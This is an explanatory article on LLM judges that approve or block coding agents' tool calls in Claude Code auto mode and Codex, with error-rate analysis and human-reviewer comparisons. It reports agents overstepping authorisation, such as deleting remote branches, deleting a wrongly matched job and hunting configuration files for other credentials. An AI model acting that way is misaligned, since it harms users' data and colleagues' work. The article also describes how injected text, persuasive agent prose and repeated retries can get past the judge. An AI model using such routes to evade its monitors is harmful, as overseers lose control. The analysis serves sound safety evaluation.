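# Using one fixed language model to approve or block an AI agent's tool calls

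## What it means to let one fixed model approve an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The model only writes text, but some of that text is a request, such as to run a command, which the program around the model carries out. Such a request is called a tool call. Tool calls range from opening a file to erasing a company's database, so agents have usually stopped before the riskier ones and waited for a person to approve them. The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, can now have a second language model decide instead.

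The acting model does the user's task. A second model, the judge, reads a proposed tool call and returns a verdict to allow or block it. Anthropic calls the judge a "classifier", and OpenAI calls it a "reviewer". The judge is usually a specific version of one model, and it gives the verdicts for most people who keep the product's default settings.

### One tool call, from request to verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent mishaps, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work. It can exist on the user's own machine (a local branch) and on a shared server (a remote branch), where colleagues may depend on it. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and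 issued a command to delete those.

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting that uses a judge. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order of checks in this mode. Claude Code first compares the command with written rules, in which the user or an employer may have listed commands to allow, deny or ask about. A match usually decides the outcome immediately. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows almost any action that only reads and almost any edit to a file inside the project folder. The agent's listing of the branches would normally pass at this point. Nearly everything else goes to the judge, including the deletion, which is neither a read nor an edit to a project file.

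The judge bases its decision on the user's messages and the proposed command. Anthropic thinks it should block this command because the request was vague, nobody can undo the deletion, and the user may have meant only the local branches. A block does not end the session. Claude Code passes the refusal back to the acting model, which can then look for a safer option, such as asking the user which remote branches to delete. If the judge allows the command, it runs immediately without human review. If no usable verdict comes back, for example because the judge's answer is garbled, Claude Code blocks the action. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, where the action would run.

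OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a slightly different place for the judge in Codex. The acting model works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. The judge reviews only requests to go beyond those limits that would otherwise have gone to a person. The branch deletion would reach this judge too if the sandbox blocked network access, because the command has to contact a server.

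A language model can consider what the user asked for in ordinary language, while a written rule works only on the text of a command. For example, Git deletes a remote branch through a variant of `git push`, the command that also uploads ordinary work. Allowing every `git push` would therefore allow the deletion, while denying every `git push` would block the programmer's daily work. A narrower rule could single out deletions, but it would still treat a user who said "clean up old branches" the same as one who said "delete the remote branch login-test", because it doesn't take their requests into account.

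A sandbox limits damage regardless of what the user intended, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and Anthropic notes that anything needing network or host access breaks the isolation. People can judge intent well, but they tire of approval prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The judge does something that the older safeguards do badly, but it introduces a new uncertainty. A written rule gives the same answer every time, and one can check it by reading it. A language model offers neither assurance, though one can count its mistakes. OpenAI describes its own version as "not a deterministic security guarantee".

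### Counting the judge's errors

A judge can err by approving a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions it approves. Recall is the share of dangerous actions it blocks, which equals one minus the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Anthropic tested the judge behind auto mode on two sets of real tool calls from its own staff. One held 52 overeager actions, meaning actions by an agent that was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The other held 10,000 calls from ordinary use. Anthropic published percentages, and they correspond to roughly these counts:

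| | Judge blocks | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Ordinary calls, taken as harmless | about 40 | about 9,960 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is 9 out of 52, or 17%, so recall is 83%. The false positive rate is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. The false negative rate is based on only 52 cases, so one more miss would have raised it by about two percentage points.

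The two rates need to be read together, because a judge that blocked every call would have perfect recall but be useless. The chance that a given block is correct also depends on how common dangerous calls are. If, for illustration, one call in a thousand were dangerous, then out of 10,000 calls the judge would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable if the agent only has to retry once after a mistaken block, but much less so if every block halts its work.

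### Versions, aliases and the rest of the configuration

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and a model version is one such set with a name. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to change the weights behind an existing model ID and to release every update under a new ID. An alias, by contrast, is a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time.

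Exact version names and aliases are easy to confuse. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is an exact version, but `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which has the same format, is an alias for the latest dated release of that model, whose exact name is `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Claude Code also accepts the alias `sonnet`, which can select different models on the same day depending on the service. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Model configuration* listed it as Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own service, Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud, and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's own service for renting models.

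Pinning means naming one exact version for the judge, so that it changes only when someone chooses to change it. The judge's version need not depend on which model is acting, because the judge can receive a separate request with its own instructions. When auto mode launched in March 2026, the acting model could be Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The documentation at the time, quoted in developer Simon Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, stated that the judge ran on Sonnet 4.6 whichever model the user had picked for the session. By November the default judge was Sonnet 5, and Anthropic had added a setting that lets users name an exact version. The choice of judge can still depend on the acting model. For example, if an organisation's list of permitted models leaves out the default judge, the session's acting model usually gives the verdicts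 instead.

The version is only one of the things that determine a verdict. Together they make up the judge configuration:

- the model version, that is, the weights;
- the instructions, which in Claude Code combine a fixed text from Anthropic with editable lists of what to block, what to except and which places to trust;
- the input, meaning how much of the conversation and of the agent's earlier work the judge gets to read;
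- the reasoning setting, which governs whether and at what length the model works through a case before it answers (Anthropic's judge does so only for calls that a quick first pass has flagged);
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word;
- the serving software, which runs the weights on the provider's machines.

The judge's input can matter as much as the model. Claude Code withholds the results of earlier tool calls from the judge to keep hostile text in files and web pages from reaching it. In the branch case, the judge would therefore see the delete command but not the list of branches the agent had fetched, so it could not check that the branches were old. OpenAI typically shows its judge the relevant tool outputs, so the same model might well return different verdicts in the two systems.

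Customers also can't control some of these parts. Developers used to be able to reduce randomness with a setting called temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists that setting as removed from the October 2026 version of the company's programming interface, and even under earlier versions the newer Claude models reject any value but the default. Anthropic also warns that updates to its serving software occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour while the model ID and weights stay the same.

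Drift is a change over time in the model's verdicts on the same inputs. Pinning the model prevents drift caused by new weights, but not drift from other causes.

### For and against pinning

One reason to pin the judge's model is that test results apply only to the model tested. Anthropic obtained its 17% and 0.4% figures with a judge running on Sonnet 4.6. If another model replaces it, the new judge may be better, but the same calls have to be run again to find out. An average improvement can also hide a decline on particular tasks. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a contributor quotes the company's 2023 explanation for letting customers pin versions, which was that most measurements improve with a new release but performance on some tasks may get worse. For a judge, one of those tasks could be telling a vague request from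 a specific one.

Pinning also lets a team investigate old verdicts. Suppose a judge allowed a deletion in June, and in November the team wants to know why. If the June version is still available and the conversation is on file, the team can submit the same tool call to the same judge again. They would have to do this several times because, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a language model's output is not deterministic. But they could at least find out whether the verdict was typical or a fluke. Pinning also makes it easier to compare results over time. If the number of blocks doubles in a month while the judge configuration stays the same, the cause is probably the acting model, the users or their tasks.

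An operator who specifies an exact model version can test a new version before switching to it, whereas with an alias the provider decides when to switch. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new release in less than a week, and it recommended exact versions in production for consistent behavior.

However, a customer can pin a hosted model only until the provider retires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Sonnet 4.5, whose ID carries a date in September 2025, got 61 days' notice and was retired at the end of November 2026. The earliest retirement date for Sonnet 4.6 is 17 February 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives notice periods of six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants such as those made for Codex, and possibly only two weeks for previews. A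 company that resells access can drop a model before its maker does. GitHub (2026) set 1 September 2026 as the date for dropping Sonnet 4.6 from its Copilot assistant for most customers, more than five months before Anthropic's earliest retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail, so a judge pinned to one stops giving verdicts unless a fallback model replaces it. In either case, it may be impossible to re-examine the June deletion.

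A pinned judge can also stay in use too long before it is retired. Acting models change every few months. In November 2026, a Claude Code user could have Opus 5.5 do the work and keep Sonnet 4.6, the judge from the March launch, to check it. A stronger acting model may write longer scripts, whose effects are harder to work out from the text, and attackers can keep studying a judge that doesn't change. How much this matters in practice is unclear. Part of the problem can also be addressed without changing the judge's weights. After outside testers found attacks that got past its judge, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Retirement is a nuisance for anyone auditing old verdicts, but it limits how old a judge can get.

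The last objection is that a single judge repeats its errors at scale. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and by November Anthropic had made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan and every cloud provider. If the default judge tends to treat some phrase as permission to delete, it will tend to do so in all those sessions. This is an argument against relying on one judge more than against pinning it, because an alias that moves everybody to the same new model in the same week spreads that model's errors just as widely. Organisations that pinned different versions would spread the risk a little, provided those versions did not miss the same actions.

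## Claude Code auto mode: how the judge decides and how often it errs

The 17% miss rate and 0.4% false positive rate are for the March 2026 version of the judge, whose model and rules have since changed. Anthropic described that version in some detail, including the alternatives it had tried and the errors the judge tended to make.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, or it may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared machine for a test machine. Hostile text may have hijacked it. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. The judge should block the action in all four cases, but Anthropic tuned it for the first two because it had examples of them from its own testing. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the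 most similar name on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete it. In another, the agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Both look like ordinary problem-solving taken too far, so a judge can't detect them by checking for hostile intent.

### Which calls reach the judge

Claude Code sorts tool calls into three tiers and sends only the third to the judge. The first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and any commands the user has chosen to always allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and launching subagents, which are additional agents that take over part of the work.

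Some users had told Claude Code to allow every shell command, or every Python script, to avoid permission prompts. These rules would keep the commands that could do the most damage from ever reaching the judge, so Claude Code sets them aside when auto mode starts. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to set aside can't be complete.

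Claude Code doesn't send edits inside the project to the judge, so that routine programming isn't delayed. Anthropic justifies this by saying that a programmer can review such edits through version control, but that review happens only after the edits are made. An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, partly because of file edits that no judge had checked.

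### What the instructions tell it to do

Most of the judge's instructions are fixed text shared by all customers. One part explains how to work out what an action does. If the acting model writes a script and then runs it, the judge has to evaluate the script's contents, and a chain of commands counts as one action. Another part explains how to determine what the user has authorised. The judge treats what the user asked for as authorised and what the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to act.

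Customers can edit the policy, which sits in three slots in the middle of this text. The first lists the code repositories, web domains and storage that the judge should trust. By default it includes only the repository the user is working in. The second lists what to block, with more than twenty default rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code, and skipping review or disturbing other people's work. The third lists exceptions.

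The default rules, some of which Willison reproduced on launch day, are quite specific. One exception lets the agent install software packages that the project already lists, but not packages it picks itself, because attackers publish packages under names that resemble popular ones. The rules also name deleting a remote branch as an action to block.

The judge applies the block rules first, then the exceptions, and then checks whether the user wanted the action. It can therefore allow an action that matches a block rule if the user clearly requested it.

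Willison was not convinced, pointing out that a project which lists a package without fixing its version could install a malicious release under the exception for listed packages. Attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a widely used programming library, on the morning of the launch. The judge would be following its instructions correctly by allowing such an installation, so a better model with the same instructions would allow it too. Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access, and Anthropic's launch announcement also recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment.

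### What the judge reads, and what it can't check

Claude Code gives the judge only the user's messages and the tool calls, withholding the acting model's prose and the tool results.

Anthropic removes the acting model's prose because it could persuade the judge to make a bad decision. A model trying to finish a task can give a plausible reason for almost any step, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic also found that the judge rarely needs the tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to some web address, and the agent obeys. The judge never reads the file, but it can still block the call because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

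Anthropic tried two other inputs. When the judge also saw the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and let the agent's account of its own work influence the verdict. When the judge saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, its miss rate was the lowest of the three. But it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for, because it could no longer tell a requested deletion from an unrequested one. Anthropic gives no figures for either variant, so it is unclear how much better the chosen input works.

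Stripping the tool results protects only the judge, because the acting model still reads them. A separate scanner therefore checks each result first and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. To succeed, an attack has to get past the scanner and then lead the agent to make a tool call that the judge classifies as both safe and in line with the user's request.

With this design, the judge often can't tell where a detail in a command came from. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or may have made it up. The judge receives the same command in both cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design makes the judge more resistant to prompt injection.

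According to Anthropic, by September 2026 the judge blocked forced deletions of folders if the command identified the folder only by a variable (a placeholder for a value) set from earlier command output. The judge cannot determine what such a command would delete. It lifts the block if the user names the exact path, or if the agent retries with the path written out in full. Anthropic has also started to give the judge selected facts separately. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the judge.

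A subagent takes its orders from the main agent, and in the subagent's transcript those orders appear where the user's message would normally be. A judge reading that transcript would conclude that the user had asked for everything. Anthropic therefore described a check when the main agent hands over a task, while the judge can still compare the task with the user's actual words. The judge also reviews the subagent's actions after it finishes, and if it finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results without discarding them. Anthropic's September documentation says that versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 did not evaluate the task before the subagent started, so early users of auto mode apparently did not have the handover check.

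### Two stages, and what the second one costs

Sonnet 4.6 judged each call in up to two stages. In the first, it answered with a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces), either "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Its instructions for this stage were to err on the side of blocking. If it answered "no", the action ran. If it answered "yes", the same model received the same input again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Because the two requests were nearly identical, the provider could reuse most of the processing from the first. The slow, compute-heavy reasoning ran only on calls that the first stage flagged.

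Anthropic tested both the first stage alone and the complete process on the 10,000 calls from its employees' ordinary work, the 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration (sending private data to someone who shouldn't have it). Many of these attempts were disguised.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
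| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage sees only the calls that the first stage flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch dangerous calls that the first stage missed, and it may release some that were correctly flagged. Of the 10,000 ordinary calls, the first stage flagged about 850, and the second released about 810 of those (95%). Of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts, the first stage flagged 982, and the second released 39 of those (4%). The second stage's reasoning therefore separates harmless from dangerous calls rather well, but the 39 attempts it released make up most of the 57 that got through.

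Both stages used the same weights. Changing the closing instruction and letting the model reason changed the false positive rate by a factor of about twenty, more than many model upgrades would. If a team fixes the model but lets its instructions vary, much of the judge's behaviour can still change.

### How firm the figures are

The judge missed nine of 52 overeager actions, a rate of 17.3%, but another 52 might easily have produced six misses or twelve. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, gives the range of true miss rates compatible with the data. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/52. Here it runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The exfiltration figure is much more precise, with an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%, because it rests on 1,000 cases.

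The 6.6% miss rate also doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, since three misses out of 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain this. It may have averaged several runs of a judge whose answers vary, in which case the 17% could also be an average, but this is a guess. Either way, the full process missed only five or six more overeager actions than the first stage did.

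The interval accounts only for random sampling error, but the way Anthropic assembled the 52 cases could also bias the estimate. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a judge may well find harder to catch too. Anthropic also used this set while designing the judge, both to tune the first stage and to compare different inputs. A judge usually performs somewhat better on the cases its designers worked with than on new ones. Both problems suggest that the true miss rate is more likely to be above 17% than below it, but we can't tell from them how large the difference is.

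The 0.4% figure is also uncertain. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the ordinary calls were harmless, so a few of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct. It also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which would never have reached the judge. If they do, the judge blocked more than 0.4% of the ordinary calls it reviewed.

### Mistaking loose wording for consent

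In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly detected that the command would delete something or change shared infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before anyone adds them to a project. The agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the shared server and can destroy other people's work. The judge allows it because the user's request seems related. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the judge treated that as lasting permission.

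This error occurs at the last step of the judge's procedure, where a user's request can allow an action that matched a block rule. It may also help explain why the judge did better on exfiltration. In a normal session, users say many things that resemble permission to tidy up, but very little that resembles permission to send passwords to a stranger. This explanation is only plausible, because the two sets also differ in other ways, including that one is real and the other artificial.

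Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. In the experiment without user messages, the judge could not take consent into account. It missed the fewest actions that should have been blocked, but it also frustrated users by blocking actions they had approved. A stricter reading of consent has both effects to a lesser degree, which may explain why rewording the instructions didn't help.

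Anthropic's later documentation is fairly strict about what counts as a user's authorisation. Its October 2026 configuration guide says that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. By November, Anthropic was telling users that even "you can force-push" would not lift a block, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and the judge is supposed to block the next one again. The March instructions to the judge were already conservative about authorisation. These are all instructions, and how often the judge now follows them would have to be measured.

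Prohibitions stated in the conversation have a similar weakness. If a user writes "don't push", the judge treats this as a reason to block every push, but it has to find the sentence in the conversation each time. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the prohibition no longer applies if that sentence is removed. Anthropic advises writing a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

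The acting model also tends to overstep more when a request is vague. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and three other coding agents with no permission gate, on harmless tasks that offered opportunities to go too far. In one task, the user wants a folder tidied, and the folder contains the only copy of some production passwords. When the prompt for Claude Code spelled out what the user consented to, none of the paired runs included an overeager action. When the researchers deleted that statement and changed nothing else, 17.1% did. (This figure measures how often the agent oversteps and is unrelated to the judge's 17%.) The judge therefore has little information about the user's limits in the same sessions where the agent is more likely to exceed them.

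Language models can follow permissions that are clearly stated. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed eight judges the same operation several times and changed only the evidence of permission, for example by revoking a delegation. They did not test Anthropic's judge. On 160 cases, half of them forbidden, two judges made no mistakes, while the worst general-purpose model allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. But these permissions were fairly explicit, and three security experts working separately agreed on 186 of the full set of 200 cases. Experts might agree less often on whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push, and some of the misses by Anthropic's judge probably come from requests to which the user never gave a precise meaning.

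### What the rates mean in use

The effect of these error rates in practice depends on what share of the reviewed calls are dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't give that figure. Qu and colleagues designed their scenarios to tempt the agent, so those can't be used to estimate it either. The first column below therefore lists assumed shares. The other columns are calculated from a miss rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, applied to 100,000 reviewed calls.

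| Assumed share of dangerous calls | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | about 400 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | about 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | about 400 | 2% |

The middle row repeats the earlier illustration on a larger scale, and again about one block in six is right. False alarms stay near 400 in every row because almost all calls are harmless. At these error rates, half of the blocks would be right only if at least about one in 200 reviewed calls were dangerous. The 17 misses are also uncertain, since the interval for the miss rate allows from 9 to 30.

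Under the assumption in the middle row, the first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 dangerous calls, but it would also block about 8,500 harmless ones, so only about one block in ninety would be correct. Adding the second stage lets about ten more dangerous calls through and removes about 8,100 false alarms, or nearly 800 for each additional miss. This tradeoff looks sensible if most of the missed calls do recoverable damage, such as deleting a branch that a colleague can restore, but much less so on a machine with access to a production database.

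The judge's value also depends on what the user would do without it. Someone who had switched off all permission checks would have let all 100 dangerous calls through. Someone who reads every command carefully might have caught more than 83, and Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for such a user. It recommends against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic later examined how many people do read carefully, in a study with 1,053 paid testers.

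### What happens after a block

If most blocks are mistaken, it matters how they affect the user. Jing and colleagues warn that people who get too many mistaken blocks may disable the safeguard or grant broader permissions. Even at a rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 reviewed calls would have a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, assuming these errors occur at random.

However, few false alarms interrupt the user, because the denial goes back to the acting model, as in the branch example. The model is also told to look for a safer way and not to try to get around the block. At the software company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the judge is useful and doesn't slow people down, although one can't tell from this figure alone how many of those denials were right.

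After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops acting on the judge's approval alone and goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, so the limit of twenty covers denials that are spread out. Users can't change either limit.

If false alarms were random, they would almost never reach these limits. At a rate of 0.4%, twenty denials would take about 5,000 harmless reviewed calls, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely. In practice the judge's mistakes come in clusters. If it hasn't been told that a storage server belongs to the user's company, it will probably block every upload to that server. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the judge lacks information about the user's infrastructure. Adding the server to the list of trusted places fixes this. The limits also catch an agent that keeps trying to do something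 the user wouldn't want.

Letting the agent try again carries some risk, because the judge may miss a later attempt. If the judge had an 83% chance of blocking each dangerous attempt, independently of the others, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would get at least one past it 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that has blocked something once will tend to block it again on the same evidence, and an agent that follows its instructions will propose something safer.

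The limits are therefore most valuable in unattended runs, where Anthropic has relaxed them. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit, because there was no user to ask. By September, Anthropic said that the agent carries on working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. The limits therefore no longer stop an agent that keeps trying in an unattended run.

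## The August 2026 tests: the judge against human reviewers and against another product

For many Claude Code users, the judge replaces a habit of clicking "approve". Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it reported 97%. Anthropic infers that many people no longer read each command.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a flawless reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Other figures that Anthropic published in August are better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply approve everything. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule broad enough to let practically any command run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so without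 a judge those sessions would have had no review.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

To compare the judge with people who do see prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

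The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester blocked. The other counts in the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Judge blocks | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
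| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the judge and a tester approved it, they would have blocked 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the judge missed, or about 5%. The 95% interval for that share is roughly 2% to 11%, and even at 11% the combined catch rate would be only about 90%.

The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the judge caught, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the judge's, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116. A shortfall that large is unlikely to be chance if the 1,053 cases are independent, so some commands probably looked harmless to both. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few dozen, one deceptive command could explain much of the pattern, and the 89% would be much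 less precise than a rate from 1,053 independent cases.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is barely above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject. The judge's block rate didn't change with session length. Part of the human decline could have another cause, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been overrepresented among those who reached the fiftieth prompt.

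A similar trend appears in ordinary work, though with code rather than commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on the code fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, and the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller. The higher approval rate doesn't by itself mean that reviewers missed more faults, and some of the added trust may have been deserved.

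Anthropic reports no false positive rate for either the testers or the judge in its experiment. Mistaken blocks by the judge probably wouldn't reverse the result, since the March judge blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this for the August comparison.

The judge's 11% miss rate here also doesn't show that it had improved since March, when it missed 17% of the overeager actions. Its usual mistake in March was to treat loose wording as consent. In this study the experimenters inserted the dangerous command themselves, so the conversation probably contained little that resembled permission for it, which should have made the judge's task easier. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks from the AI safety company Apollo Research. These three rates cover different kinds of dangerous action, and none is the miss rate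 for everyday use.

### Would a careful owner do better?

Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The study is fairly convincing on this point, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large for the problems above to explain. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, but he accepts that a judge is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

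Concluding that human review is worth almost nothing once there is a judge would be a bigger step. If the testers approved the deletion of a database, they lost no data of their own and had no colleagues to face, and they could reasonably assume that nobody would let them do real damage in a study. It is also unclear how similar they were to the people who normally approve an agent's commands. Anthropic calls them testers in its text and developers in a chart caption.

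The testers also lacked the knowledge of the environment that makes an owner's review valuable. An owner may know which server is live, whose job "abc123" is, and which old-looking branches a colleague still needs. The judge doesn't see tool results, so it often can't infer this. An owner might therefore be best at catching the cases the judge misses, but the experiment couldn't measure that with these testers.

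Someone who caught half of the 116 dangerous commands the judge missed would have cut the number that got through to 58 and raised the combined catch rate to 94.5%. The testers would have cut that number only to 110.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a feature on Anthropic's customers, describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work. When a session touches production infrastructure, he switches it off and verifies each tool call by hand. In the announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic repeated its advice to review high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand.

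It's less clear how many people behave like Kunsman. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same.

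Higher stakes didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

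These are self-reports from volunteers, and approving a routine web request without much thought can be sensible. The survey doesn't show how many dangerous actions anyone approved, but it does count against the idea that the testers were careless only because the systems weren't theirs. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of code changes, less often gave unthinking approval to destructive commands, changes to production settings and access to sensitive data.

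How carefully the same person reviews requests can also vary from one to the next. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. These people examined an action more or less closely depending on its consequences, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. The paper also describes an experiment by a researcher named Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote policies in advance. The written policies stopped less overreach than either other method, and when prompts appeared, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Like Anthropic's testers, though, the participants were supervising a simulation.

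Even careful people would find it hard to stay attentive while checking calls that a good judge had already screened, because they would find so few mistakes. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, reviewers like Anthropic's testers would catch a dangerous call that the judge had missed about once in 175,000 calls. At five seconds a call, that is about 240 hours of reading. Even an owner who caught half of the judge's misses would find only about one in every 18,000 calls.

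The obvious remedy is to ask people less often, and about more important things. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a prototype that did this. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved about 90% of the agent's actions as routine and sent anything sensitive to a person. Someone who sees one call in ten reaches the fiftieth prompt only after 500 calls, so the decline that Anthropic measured should set in later. But if the model wrongly approves a dangerous call as routine, the person never sees it. Kunsman avoids this by deciding from the task, before the agent proposes any calls, whether to review every call himself. This works only if he can tell in advance which sessions are risky.

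### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

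The agent did something harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at a severity of 7 or more, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Comparing them shows how often dangerous attempts succeed if the pipeline detects such attempts equally well in both modes, but it misleads if the pipeline flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual mode. For example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involved serious unintended harm and were all flagged, the two modes would be equally harmful. But if the pipeline flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and only 380 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%. Anthropic doesn't describe how the pipeline works or give the number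 of sessions, so readers can't rule out this bias or calculate a margin of error.

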